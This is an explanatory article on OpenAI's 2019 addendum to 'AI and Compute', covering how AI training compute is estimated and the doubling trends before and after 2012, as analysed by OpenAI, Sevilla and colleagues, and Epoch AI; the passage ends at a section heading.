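# OpenAI's 2019 addendum to "AI and Compute": training compute before and after 2012

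## What the addendum is and what it measures

The computation that researchers used to train prominent AI systems doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, close to the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards denser computer chips. From 2012 it doubled about every 3.4 months. Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published this comparison for the AI company OpenAI in November 2019, under the heading "Addendum: Compute used in older headline results". They added it to *AI and compute*, an OpenAI blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez dated 16 May 2018.

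The addendum consists of a few paragraphs and some charts. Sastry and his co-authors applied the method from the 2018 post to older systems and did not describe it separately, so any judgement of the addendum has to start with that post. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, who later built a larger dataset of the same kind, count 15 systems in the original analysis and ten older papers in the addendum (*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, 2022).

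### The 2018 post

Amodei and Hernandez plotted 15 systems from 2012 to 2017. The earliest is AlexNet, a neural network that classifies photographs. The 2018 headline comparison is between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without records of human games. According to OpenAI, AlphaGo Zero took more than 300,000 times as much computation to train as AlexNet.

The doubling time comes from a log-linear fit, a straight line through the logarithm of compute plotted against date. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year. With a doubling time of 3.4 months, compute grows by a factor of about 11.5 a year, which Amodei and Hernandez rounded to "a factor of 10 each year". With a doubling time of two years, it grows by 41% a year. The 300,000-fold rise is about 18 doublings, which take a little over five years at 3.4 months each.

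Amodei and Hernandez credited part of the growth to custom hardware that performs more operations for a given price, but they gave more weight to researchers' ability to use many chips at once and willingness to pay for them. Between 2012 and 2014, most of the results on their chart used one to eight GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do many calculations in parallel), each rated at 1 to 2 trillion operations per second. Between 2014 and 2016, the large-scale results used 10 to 100 GPUs, each rated at 5 to 10 trillion. After that, new techniques such as training on very large batches of examples let researchers use more chips to train one model.

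### What the figures count

Training is the stage in which a program adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, by working through examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. The basic unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one addition or one multiplication. FLOPS usually means floating-point operations per second, a measure of speed.

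Amodei and Hernandez used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day. It equals 10^15 operations per second for one day of 86,400 seconds, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI rounds this to 10^20 and compares the unit to the kilowatt-hour, which likewise multiplies a rate by a time. The count follows a few rules:

- An addition and a multiplication are two operations.
- Every operation has the same weight, whatever its numerical precision.
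- The figures are estimates of operations actually performed, below the theoretical maximum of the hardware.
- Ensembles, in which researchers combine the outputs of several models, do not enter the count.

The addendum also covers only training. It excludes expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules, although these attracted substantial investment before 2012. The finding therefore applies to systems that learn, not to spending on AI as a whole.

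Training compute is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip or the capacity of a data centre. Chip speed doesn't measure how many chips a project used or for how long. Amodei and Hernandez argued that compute per model was the measure most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are, and that it differs greatly from the total compute available, because limits on parallel work restrict how much hardware one training run can use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which measures the machines themselves, lists among its limitations that theoretical performance need not correspond to usefulness for large-scale training.

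The third is the compute required to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Tom Brown found in OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy had halved every 16 months since 2012, until it took 44 times less than the original. Researchers needed less compute for an old result even as they used far more on new ones. The addendum tracks only the compute used for new results. It doesn't adjust for better algorithms, which made a petaflop/s-day in 2017 yield more capability than one in 2012.

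### Which systems are headline results

Amodei and Hernandez chose systems that were relatively well known, that used a lot of compute for their time, and whose creators had published enough information to estimate that compute. OpenAI gives no numerical threshold for any of these conditions, so the selection was a matter of judgement.

The selection of systems was also somewhat uneven. The chart includes DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari video games, at 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about one two-hundredth of AlexNet's figure from the year before. The fitted line therefore doesn't trace successive records, although most of the points lie well above the compute used in ordinary practice.

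The post separately lists important results that used little compute. The paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind later language models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days in June 2017. AlphaGo Zero, from the same year, used roughly 1,700, or about 19,000 times as much, based on multiplying AlexNet's figure by 300,000. Amodei and Hernandez left the list out of their quantitative analysis. Including every influential paper would give a different trend, and the 3.4-month figure does not describe typical AI research.

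The phrase "a single model" also covers different kinds of totals. For Neural Architecture Search, a method that designs networks automatically, the total includes the training of 12,800 candidate networks. That is a reasonable measure of the compute needed to get the result, but the AlexNet estimate covers the training of only one network and none of the experiments that preceded it.

### Estimating AlexNet's compute in two ways

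The first method counts operations from the design of the network. For AlexNet it goes as follows:

1. Processing one image takes about 0.75 billion add-multiply steps. This is the forward pass, in which the network turns an input into an answer.
2. Each step contains one addition and one multiplication, so the count doubles.
3. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. The count therefore triples.
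4. The network saw 1.2 million images 90 times each, which makes 108 million passes.

*Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI, explains the factor of three. In each layer, the backward pass calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and on its inputs. Each of these two calculations takes about as much work as the forward pass, so the forward and backward passes together take about three times as much work as the forward pass alone.

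OpenAI reports the result as 470 × 10^15 operations, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. (The factors as printed multiply out to 0.0056. The difference is too small to matter here.)

The second method starts from the hardware. AlexNet's creators wrote that training took five to six days on two GTX 580 GPUs. Amodei and Hernandez took the midpoint of 5.5 days and a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 operations per second for each chip. Chips seldom reach their peak, partly because they wait for data to arrive from memory, so the calculation also needs a utilisation rate, the share of peak speed that the training run achieves. They assumed 33%:

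2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The estimates differ by 7%. The comparison is a useful check because the first method, counting operations, does not depend on the assumed utilisation. The operation count implies that AlexNet's chips ran at about 31% of their peak.

Amodei and Hernandez counted operations for most of the papers and relied on GPU time for "a significant minority". Where they had the information for both methods, they compared the results. OpenAI prints both for five systems:

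| System | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | GPU time (petaflop/s-days) | Ratio of GPU time to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.07 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.09 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 | 1.4 |

The two estimates for Deep Speech 2 agree partly because the second uses a utilisation rate of 50%. At the usual 33%, the second estimate would fall to 0.16 and the gap would approach a factor of two. Amodei and Hernandez did say they departed from 33% where they had more specific information.

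The least certain published calculation is for Google's Neural Machine Translation. Its production version trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data as the research version, but passed over the data once instead of ten times, which implies 10 to 100 times as much compute. Amodei and Hernandez multiplied by the geometric mean, about 32, which could by itself be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

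OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two to three overall, and confirmed most of the estimates with the systems' creators. Later experience makes this margin plausible. In Epoch AI's experiments with image networks on single GPUs, utilisation ranged from 30% to 75%. Within that range, a guess of 33% is wrong by a factor of 2.3 at most. According to *Estimation*, the current documentation for its database, Epoch AI uses the same two methods and also prefers to count operations where possible. Its most confident category of estimate allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction.

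Errors of that size have little effect on the trend after 2012 because the total rise is so large. If the AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero estimates were both wrong by a factor of three, in opposite directions, a doubling time calculated from those two systems alone would lie between about 2.9 and 4.1 months. For the systems before 2012, Sastry and his co-authors aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

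### Moore's law and the correction to the post

Intel's *Moore’s Law* (2023) defines Moore's law as the observation that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit doubles every two years with minimal rise in cost. Transistors are the tiny switches that make up a chip. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he revised the doubling period to two years.

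Many writers use Moore's law to describe the speed of a chip or the number of operations that a dollar buys, though strictly it concerns neither. Sevilla and colleagues note that people often simplify it to a doubling of computing performance every two years, and Hernandez and Brown explicitly used the name for a two-year trend in the cost of an operation. Another common version has an 18-month period. Wikipedia's article *Moore's law* traces it to David House, an Intel executive who reasoned in 1975 that chip performance would double about every 18 months if transistor counts doubled every two years.

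The 2018 post originally used a doubling time of 18 months for Moore's law. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published one day after the post, quotes the original introduction. That introduction gave a doubling time of 3.5 months for AI training compute, and only 12-fold growth since 2012 had compute doubled every 18 months. The present introduction gives 3.4 months for AI training compute and two years for Moore's law, with 7-fold growth at the slower rate. Both comparisons cover roughly five and a half years.

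The change from 3.5 to 3.4 months was just rounding. The chart caption that AI Impacts copied in May 2018 already gave 3.43 months, and neither the list of systems nor the 300,000-fold rise changed. The substantive correction was to the doubling time for Moore's law. OpenAI's feed copy of the introduction has a footnote marker named "footnote-correction" immediately after the two-year figure. The addendum's main chart also gives two years and 3.4 months, which suggests that OpenAI had settled on both figures by November 2019.

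The older AI systems in the addendum keep pace with Moore's law only if it is defined as doubling every two years. Over the 53 years from 1959 to 2012, a quantity that doubles every 18 months grows about 450 times more than one that doubles every two years, so the older systems would have fallen far behind the 18-month version. The choice of definition hardly matters for the years after 2012, because 12-fold growth under the 18-month version and 7-fold growth under the two-year version are both tiny beside 300,000-fold.

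## The first era: compute doubling about every two years, 1959 to 2012

The two-year trend is based on eleven neural networks, programs that pass numbers through connected units and learn by adjusting the strength of the connections. They are listed below with their labels from OpenAI's main chart and the years of the matching publications. Some of the years are approximate.

| Label on the chart | Year | What the system did |
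|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 1959 | Learned to sort simple patterns into classes |
| NETtalk | 1987 | Learned to pronounce written English |
| ALVINN | 1988 | Steered a vehicle along a road |
| TD-Gammon v2.1 | early 1990s | Learned backgammon by playing against itself |
| RNN for Speech | 1998 | Probably a network that set the rhythm and intonation of synthetic Mandarin |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | Read handwritten characters |
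| BiLSTM for Speech | 2005 | Identified the individual sounds in recorded speech |
| Deep Belief Nets and layer-wise pretraining | 2006 | Trained networks of many layers one layer at a time |
| Evolving LSTMs | 2009 | Used simulated evolution to design networks with a memory |
| MLP based NN breaks MNIST record | 2010 | Set a record on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits |
| Human performance on MNIST and NORB | 2012 | Came close to human accuracy on MNIST; also classified NORB, a set of photographs of toys |

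Sevilla and colleagues count ten older papers, probably because the last of these dates from 2012 itself.

### Why the estimates are rough

Sastry and his co-authors used the two methods from the 2018 post, counting operations where they could. For some systems, they reimplemented the old model and used software to count its additions and multiplications. This works without a record of the original program's running time or machine, as long as the paper describes the network and the amount of training.

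OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude because many of the papers omit details needed to estimate compute and because computer designs varied over the period. The hardware method is less reliable for old machines than for GPUs. Amodei and Hernandez assumed that ordinary processors (CPUs) reach 17% of their peak speed. They based this figure on their own experience, and it may not hold for a computer of the 1950s. The unit of compute is also less clear for older models. Epoch AI notes that the relevant operations in some of them were on whole numbers, and counts those instead of floating-point operations.

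A tenfold error equals about three and a third doublings, or more than six years of growth on a two-year trend, so each of the older points could be that much too early or too late. Sastry and his co-authors drew a separate chart with error bars on every estimate, and wrote that it was "difficult to draw a strong conclusion from this data alone".

### One point for the early decades

The chart has no system between the perceptron in 1959 and NETtalk in 1987, a gap of 28 of the era's 53 years. The perceptron alone determines the early end of the trend line.

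How much does it matter if the perceptron's figure is wrong? In a least-squares fit, the usual way to draw a line through scattered points, a point has more influence on the slope the further it lies from the average date. The average date of the eleven systems is about 1997. The perceptron lies 38 years before it, and none of the others lies much more than 15 years away. If the logarithm of one point changes by Δy, the slope changes by

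Δslope = Δy × (date − average date) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the average date)

The sum for the eleven systems is about 2,330, of which the perceptron contributes roughly 60%. A tenfold error (Δy = 1) therefore changes the slope by 38 ÷ 2,330, or 0.016 orders of magnitude a year. A two-year doubling time corresponds to a slope of 0.151. If the other ten points stay where they are, the results are:

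| True compute of the perceptron | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the estimate | 22 months |
| Equal to the estimate | 24 months |
| 10 times the estimate | 27 months |
| 1,000 times the estimate | about 36 months |

The estimate of "about two years" still holds if the data contain an error of the size that OpenAI allowed for. It would not hold with a thousandfold error, which is less unlikely than it seems. A table that Epoch AI published from its database has two entries for perceptrons from the same laboratory. The first, dated 1957, is listed at 690,000 FLOP, close to the bottom of OpenAI's chart, where the axis starts at about 860,000. The second, dated 1960, is listed at 720 million. These may well be different experiments, in which case neither figure is a mistake, but the doubling time then depends on which perceptron experiment is chosen to represent early machine learning.

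OpenAI's selection rule favours the higher value, because a headline result was supposed to use a lot of compute for its time. Epoch AI lists two other systems from 1959, Arthur Samuel's checkers program at 430 million FLOP and Pandemonium, a Morse code recogniser, at 600 million. Both used more than 600 times as much compute as the smaller perceptron. If the eleven-system trend line started with Samuel's program, it would show compute doubling in almost three years.

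### A larger dataset

Sevilla and colleagues tested the early trend on more systems. They collected 123 "milestone" systems published between 1952 and 2022, and their final analysis included 19 from before 2010. Each system had to learn in some explicit way, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also needed more than 1,000 citations, historical significance, a major improvement on earlier results, or use in a notable setting. The choice of systems from 2020 onwards was subjective because they had had little time to gather citations.

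The dataset counts only the final training run, because papers seldom report the trial runs before it. Sevilla and colleagues removed systems whose compute was more than two standard deviations below that of others published within a year and a half. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute, as OpenAI had done.

For the 19 early systems the doubling time came out at 21.3 months. The fitted line rises from 3 × 10^4 FLOP in 1952 to 2 × 10^14 in 2010, which allows a check:

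1. The ratio of the two ends is about 6.7 × 10^9, or 9.8 orders of magnitude.
2. Over 58 years, that is 0.17 orders of magnitude a year.
3. One doubling is 0.301 orders of magnitude, so it takes 0.301 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 1.8 years, or about 21 months.

The paper's main results table gives a doubling time of 21.3 months for this period, but the abstract gives "roughly every 20 months" and the conclusion gives 18. The 18-month figure may come from rounding, since the table lists the slope as 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. A doubling is 0.301 orders of magnitude, which at that rate takes about 1.5 years, or 18 months. The 21.3-month figure is the better one to quote.

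The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 17.0 to 29.3 months. Sevilla and colleagues calculated it by bootstrapping. They drew 1,000 random samples from their data, multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two, and fitted the line again each time. The interval includes both 18 and 24 months, so we can't tell from the data which of the two popular versions of Moore's law the early systems followed. It is probably too narrow, because a factor of two is a small allowance for systems whose compute OpenAI estimated only to within an order of magnitude, and resampling doesn't account for milestones missing from the list.

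Two variations of the analysis gave similar doubling times. Ten of the early systems set a new record for training compute when they appeared, and compute among these doubled every 19.9 months, with an interval of 14.4 to 30.4. Sevilla and colleagues advise against relying on record-setters, because a few unusually expensive projects can dominate the trend. When they extended the period from 2009 to 2011, the sample grew to 26 systems and the doubling time was 19.6 months.

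This agreement is only partly independent confirmation. Sevilla and colleagues used OpenAI's estimation methods, and their references include most of the addendum's older papers, such as those on the perceptron, NETtalk, ALVINN and LeNet-5. The new evidence comes mainly from the systems they added.

They also considered how the survival of old papers might distort the trend. A larger dataset would contain more papers with few citations, which tend to describe experiments that used less compute. If these were spread evenly over the decades, the whole line would move down and its slope would stay the same. But obscure papers from recent years are easier to find than those from the 1960s. By this argument, a larger search would add low-compute systems mostly at the late end, lowering that end and making the early doubling time slightly longer than 21.3 months.

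### Systems from the missing decades

The 2022 dataset has since grown into Epoch AI's public database, which covers more than 3,500 models published since 1950. Epoch AI labels estimates below its most confident category "likely" (accurate to within a factor of ten) or "speculative" (to within a factor of about thirty).

Epoch AI's database partly fills the gap in OpenAI's chart, with compute estimates for nine systems from 1961 to 1986. They include an IBM program that recognized print (1963), a system that verified speakers by voice (1966), the neocognitron (1980), which was a forerunner of modern image networks, and the 1986 work on back-propagation, the method that later networks use to adjust their connections.

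None of the nine used more compute than the perceptron of 1960. The highest figure in the table stays at 720 million FLOP for 27 years, until NETtalk reaches 28 billion in 1987. Doubling every two years would have multiplied the record by more than 10,000 over that period, but it rose about 39-fold, including the jump to NETtalk.

After NETtalk, training compute grew much faster than one doubling every two years. By 2010, a language model from Johns Hopkins University had used 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP, about 1.9 million times NETtalk's figure. That is one doubling about every 13 months.

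These comparisons rest on a few systems that used a lot of compute for their time, and such outliers can distort a trend, but fits to all the systems in the table show a similar pattern:

| Systems in Epoch AI's table | Number with estimates | Fitted doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 to 2009 | 62 | about 21 months |
| 1957 to 1986 | 14 | about 5 years |
| 1987 to 2009 | 47 | about 15 months |

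The doubling time in the first row is close to Sevilla and colleagues' estimate. It has hardly changed with three times as many systems, so the bias they expected from incomplete archives has not yet appeared.

The other two rows need more caution. The 14 early systems scatter so widely that they are compatible with no growth at all. Adding just one more, Theseus, a maze-solving mechanical mouse from 1950 that Epoch AI lists at 40 operations, shortens the early doubling time from five years to three. Splitting the data at NETtalk also exaggerates the contrast, because the split was chosen after seeing the jump there. Still, the two-year figure looks more like an average of slow growth before the late 1980s and fast growth afterwards than a steady pace. OpenAI's chart could not have shown this, because it had a single early point followed by a gap, with no data on growth in between.

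At the late end of the chart, the addendum's headline results also omit two statistical language models from June 2007. Epoch AI lists them at 7.7 × 10^17 and 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, trained on 400 and 1,500 processors respectively. Both figures exceed the 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP for AlexNet, which came five years later.

### AI winters and training compute

An AI winter is a period when funding and interest fall after high expectations have failed. Histories of the field usually name two, one beginning in the mid-1970s and one in the late 1980s. Sastry and his co-authors looked for signs of these cycles in their data, found none, and concluded in the addendum that neither the winters nor the booms had made much difference to training compute over the previous half-century.

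The chart gives no evidence either way about the first AI winter, because the whole winter falls between the perceptron and NETtalk, and a line drawn across a gap in the data cannot show a dip. Epoch AI's table has a gap in nearly the same place, with no compute estimate between November 1966 and September 1975. The first system after that gap, a network called the cognitron, used about a twentieth as much compute as the speaker-verification system before it, though one low-compute experiment proves little.

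Even with more systems, errors of this size could hide an AI winter. If growth stopped completely for six years, compute would end up a factor of eight below the two-year doubling trend, which is less than the tenfold error that OpenAI allowed for each point.

In a footnote to the addendum, Sastry et al. recommend a section of an essay by the roboticist Hans Moravec on the history of computing in AI, which contains evidence against a two-year doubling. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) argues that the computing power available to AI programs "barely budged from 1 MIPS" (a million instructions per second) between 1960 and 1990, while general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold. Moravec gave falling budgets as a main cause. Support for military-related research declined sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and AI laboratories spent almost all of the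 1970s on PDP-10 computers, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. When funding improved in the early 1980s, more research groups shared it. From 1990, by Moravec's account, the power available to individual programs doubled every year.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether Moravec's history describes the typical researcher's machine or the most powerful one available to anyone in AI. He noted that some researchers had used Connection Machines, an early type of parallel supercomputer, before 1990. The distinction matters here because a headline result may come from an exceptional machine. Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money for a supercomputer and that the Connection Machines in AI laboratories got very little use. In 1992 he could get only about 40 MIPS out of one for his own robot program, while his desktop workstation ran at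 20 MIPS.

Moravec's account concerns speed, but training compute also depends on how long a program runs. If one instruction performed one operation, a 1-MIPS computer could do the 720 million operations of the 1960 perceptron in 12 minutes and NETtalk's 28 billion in about eight hours. Researchers whose hardware wasn't getting faster could still have increased training compute by running programs for longer. Epoch AI's figures suggest that they did little of this before 1987, which fits Moravec's history better than it fits a steady two-year doubling.

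The claim is better supported for the second winter. Epoch AI estimates that training TD-Gammon in 1992 took 1.8 × 10^13 FLOP, about 640 times the figure for NETtalk five years earlier, so training compute for neural networks clearly kept growing through those years. But the addendum leaves out expert systems, which attracted heavy investment before 2012, so its chart would not show even a large collapse in spending on them.

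## The break at 2012: its date, its size and the number of eras

Two straight lines always fit a set of data points at least as well as one, so a good fit is not enough to show that training compute has had two eras. The change in slope must also remain when later systems are added to the data and when the boundary between the eras is moved by a year or two.

### Four periods, two eras or three

| Scheme | Periods | What separates them |
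|---|---|---|
| 2018 post | Before 2012; 2012–2014; 2014–2016; 2016–2017 | How many chips researchers could use to train one model |
| 2019 addendum | 1959–2012; from 2012 | Rate of growth |
| Sevilla and colleagues (2022) | 1952–2010; from 2010; from late 2015 | Rate of growth at 2010; a separate group of very large models in 2015 |

The 2018 post's periods follow the growing number of GPUs in each training run. By OpenAI's account, researchers rarely used GPUs for machine learning before 2012. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days, and large-scale results over the next two years used 0.1 to 10. The main limit then was the shrinking gain from each extra chip under data parallelism, in which each chip works on a different share of the examples. From 2016, very large batches, automated network design, faster connections between chips and specialised chips such as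 Google's TPUs helped to raise that limit.

The four periods in "AI and Compute" describe how researchers kept up a single rate of growth. Amodei and Hernandez drew one line from 2012 to 2017, with no bend at 2014 or 2016, so their periods don't conflict with the addendum's two eras.

Sevilla and colleagues kept the addendum's break but moved it to 2010 and added a third era. This era begins in late 2015 with AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, and consists of models that used roughly 100 times or more the compute typical of their time. The compute used by ordinary models kept doubling every five to six months, so the third era is a second trend alongside the existing one, at a higher level of compute. Sevilla and colleagues wrote that they were not confident in the distinction between the two.

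### 2012 or 2010?

The case for placing the break at 2012 rests on AlexNet, a large neural network that ran on GPUs. In September 2012 it beat older techniques by a wide margin in ImageNet, a contest in classifying photographs. Many histories of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, start with that result.

Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 because each of these features had appeared earlier:

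- **GPUs.** Researchers had explained the value of GPUs for machine learning by 2005 and trained image networks on them by 2006. In 2009 Rajat Raina and colleagues used them for a network with 100 million parameters.
- **Depth.** In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues built networks with up to nine hidden layers (the layers between input and output), against AlexNet's eight.
- **Results.** The same group greatly improved on the previous record for handwritten digits, and a language model by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues beat every competitor on a test based on the *Wall Street Journal*.
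- **Speech recognition.** The organisers of a 2009 workshop argued that the field would need deep networks to advance. By 2012 four leading speech laboratories had published a joint paper with the same message.

The addendum's chart includes Cireşan's 2010 network as the system that broke the MNIST record, but puts it in the first era. According to Epoch AI, an image system from two months before AlexNet used about 28% more compute, so AlexNet did not set a compute record.

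The choice of year hardly affects the rates. Sevilla and colleagues fitted their data with both boundaries:

| Boundary | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 21.3 months | 5.6 months |
| 2012 | 19.6 months | 5.7 months |

They saw no jump in compute at either date, only a change of slope. If the trend bends without jumping, the best estimate of the date is the point where the two lines cross. The end points that Sevilla and colleagues give for their lines allow a rough calculation:

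1. With the boundary at 2010, the early line ends at 2 × 10^14 FLOP and the later one starts at 10^15, five times higher. That is 2.3 doublings.
2. Going back in time, the later line falls faster. The difference is 1/5.6 − 1/21.3 = 0.13 doublings a month.
3. The lines therefore meet about 18 months before the boundary, in mid-2008.

The 2012 boundary leaves a larger gap, from 3 × 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP, and the same calculation again puts the crossing in 2008. The end points have only one significant digit, so this date could be wrong by a year or so. It still suggests that a change was under way before AlexNet, which is consistent with the two large language models of 2007 that the addendum left out. Later work has tended to use the earlier date, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* also starts the deep learning era in 2010. The compute data alone would fit any date from about 2008 to 2012, so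 2012 is best read as the date of a famous result, AlexNet.

### How large the break is

Small differences in doubling time become large differences in growth:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months (addendum, before 2012) | 1.4-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 21.3 months (Sevilla and colleagues, before 2010) | 1.5-fold | 7-fold |
| 5.7 months (Sevilla and colleagues, from 2012) | 4.3-fold | about 1,500-fold |
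| 3.4 months (addendum, from 2012) | 11.5-fold | about 200,000-fold |

The best-known summary of the addendum is the headline of MIT Technology Review's 2019 report, *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times faster*. The figure is the ratio of the two doubling times, 24 months and 3.4 months, which is 7.1. This is also the ratio of the slopes of the two lines on a logarithmic chart. It is not the ratio of the growth in compute, which over five years would be about 36,000 times as much at the faster rate as at the slower one.

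Sevilla and colleagues' estimates give a ratio of 21.3 ÷ 5.7, or 3.7. Their 95% intervals are 17.0 to 29.3 months for the early period and 4.9 to 6.7 months for the later one. The ends of these intervals give ratios from 2.5 to 6.0. A ratio of 1 would mean no break, so the break is real, but "seven times" is outside this range.

The ratio is even smaller if the comparison starts in 1987. Compute in Epoch AI's table doubled about every 15 months from 1987 to 2009, and the later growth was 2.6 times as fast.

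The faster rate has lasted. Epoch AI has since fitted a line to 428 notable models published from 2010 to 2025 and found growth of 4.7-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2, although the headline figure on the same page is 4.4-fold. These rates mean doubling times of 5.4 and 5.6 months, almost the same as the 2022 estimate, which used less than a quarter as many models. For the largest language models, Epoch AI still reported fivefold growth a year since 2020 in a November 2026 update.

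### Why one estimate is 3.4 months and the other 5.7

The two modern estimates cover different years. To compare like with like, Sevilla and colleagues cut their data to the period of the 2018 post, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi. For that period they got 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2, so their data agree with OpenAI's 3.4 months. The full results, in months, are:

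| Period | All models | Ordinary models | Very large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 3.0 (from September 2015) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| Whole period | 5.7 | 5.7 | 10.7 (from September 2015) |

Sevilla and colleagues offer two readings. Either there was one trend, which slowed after 2017, or very large models split off from ordinary ones in late 2015 and OpenAI's trend line combined the two groups. They favour the second, arguing that it better predicts what happened after 2017 and that a sharp change in funding explains the split. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, which they cite, estimates that the computing needed to repeat AlphaGo Zero's experiments would cost about $35 million. Sevilla and colleagues give a figure of about $4.6 million for GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

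The 5.7-month figure reflects a change in the mix of models as well as slower growth after 2017. In the column for all models, the doubling time for the whole period is longer than for either part, which can happen only because the trend lines for the two parts don't join. The first ends at 10^21 FLOP in December 2017 and the second starts at 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. The earlier sample ends with several game-playing systems that used very large amounts of compute, while the later one has twice as many models, most of them of ordinary size.

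The evidence for a lasting third era is weaker than the evidence for the break around 2010. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the very large models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match. Other thresholds made little difference to the doubling times, but the gap between the trend lines for very large and ordinary models narrowed from a factor of more than 1,000 in 2016 to about 30 by 2022.

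Later work gives some support to the first reading, at least for the largest models. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* reports signs of a slowdown at the frontier around 2018, with growth of about fourfold a year since then. Both readings include the change of slope around 2010 and differ only on what happened after it.

### The AlphaGo systems

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are the last two points on OpenAI's chart, and AlphaGo Zero is far above the rest. A very high point at the end of the data makes the fitted line steeper. As newer models are added, that point ends up nearer the middle or start of the data and makes the line flatter. A few DeepMind systems could therefore have produced both the fast growth before 2018 and the apparent slowdown after it.

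Sevilla and colleagues accept that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, a closely related version, may not belong to the trend. Including the two in the full dataset barely changed the central estimate of the slope but added a lot of noise. The effect is clearer among models that set a new record for compute between 2016 and 2022. Excluding the two systems from this group shortened the doubling time from 8.5 to 7.5 months and raised the share of the variation that the trend line explains from 66% to 93%.

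AlphaGo Zero's figure is also disputed. The claim of a 300,000-fold rise since AlexNet implies about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but Epoch AI now lists the system at 6.5 × 10^20, about 230 times less. Epoch AI's earlier figure was above 10^23. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), which described Epoch AI's data, listed AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first two models above that level. Epoch AI's *Changelog* doesn't explain the revision.

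The likely reason is self-play. AlphaGo Zero produced its own training data by playing against itself, and before each move it ran 1,600 simulations, each of which needed a pass through the network. The published details of the system allow a separate estimate of each part:

1. One pass through the largest version of the network takes about 3.4 × 10^10 operations. It has 40 blocks of two layers, each with 256 filters, and covers a board of 19 by 19 points.
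2. *Zero performance*, a post to a mailing list on computer Go, cites 29 million games of self-play and assumes about 200 moves a game. With 1,600 passes a move, that makes 9.3 × 10^12 passes, or roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP.
3. DeepMind updated the parameters with 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. With forward and backward passes, that comes to 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

The third step gives exactly Epoch AI's current figure, and the second is within about a factor of two of OpenAI's. From this arithmetic, it seems that OpenAI counted the games and Epoch AI now counts only the updates, so both figures can be correct for what they measure.

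Whether the chart should include the compute used to play AlphaGo Zero's training games depends on the question. AlphaGo Zero could not have learned without those games, so the larger figure, which includes them, better measures the compute the result required. But AlexNet learned from existing photographs, which the project used no compute to produce. Counting only the compute used to update the networks, AlphaGo Zero used about 1,400 times as much as AlexNet instead of 300,000 times, and the doubling time between the two is 5.8 months.

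OpenAI's own points allow a direct test of how much the fitted line depends on these systems. OpenAI published calculations for 11 of the 13 others, and Epoch AI has figures for the remaining two. Least-squares fits to these data give:

| Systems in the fit | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 13 systems plus AlphaGo Zero at OpenAI's figure | 3.5 months |
| 13 systems, without AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero | 3.9 months |
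| 13 systems plus both at Epoch AI's current figures | 4.4 months |
| 12 systems, also without DQN | 4.4 months |

The objection is partly right. Without the AlphaGo systems, the doubling time gets longer, but it stays far below two years. DQN, the Atari player from 2013, affects the slope of the trend line about as much as AlphaGo Zero does. It used so little compute that it lowers the early part of the line and makes the line steeper.

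Google's translation system of September 2016 gives a simpler check because it involved no self-play. OpenAI estimates that training it took 79 petaflop/s-days, and Epoch AI's figure is within 4% of that. This is about 14,600 times as much compute as AlexNet used, or 13.8 doublings in 48 months, so compute doubled every 3.5 months. If the estimate is wrong by up to a factor of three in either direction, the doubling time is between 3.1 and 3.9 months.

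That calculation ends with a translation system that used an unusually large amount of compute. Xception, a Google image network published less than two weeks later, took 5 petaflop/s-days, and a line from AlexNet to Xception gives a doubling time of 4.9 months. In Epoch AI's table, no model exceeds the translation system until May 2018. If self-play doesn't count, the record for training compute therefore did not rise for 19 months, and it doubled about every four and a half months from AlexNet to the end of 2017.

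## What the first era implies about growth since 2012

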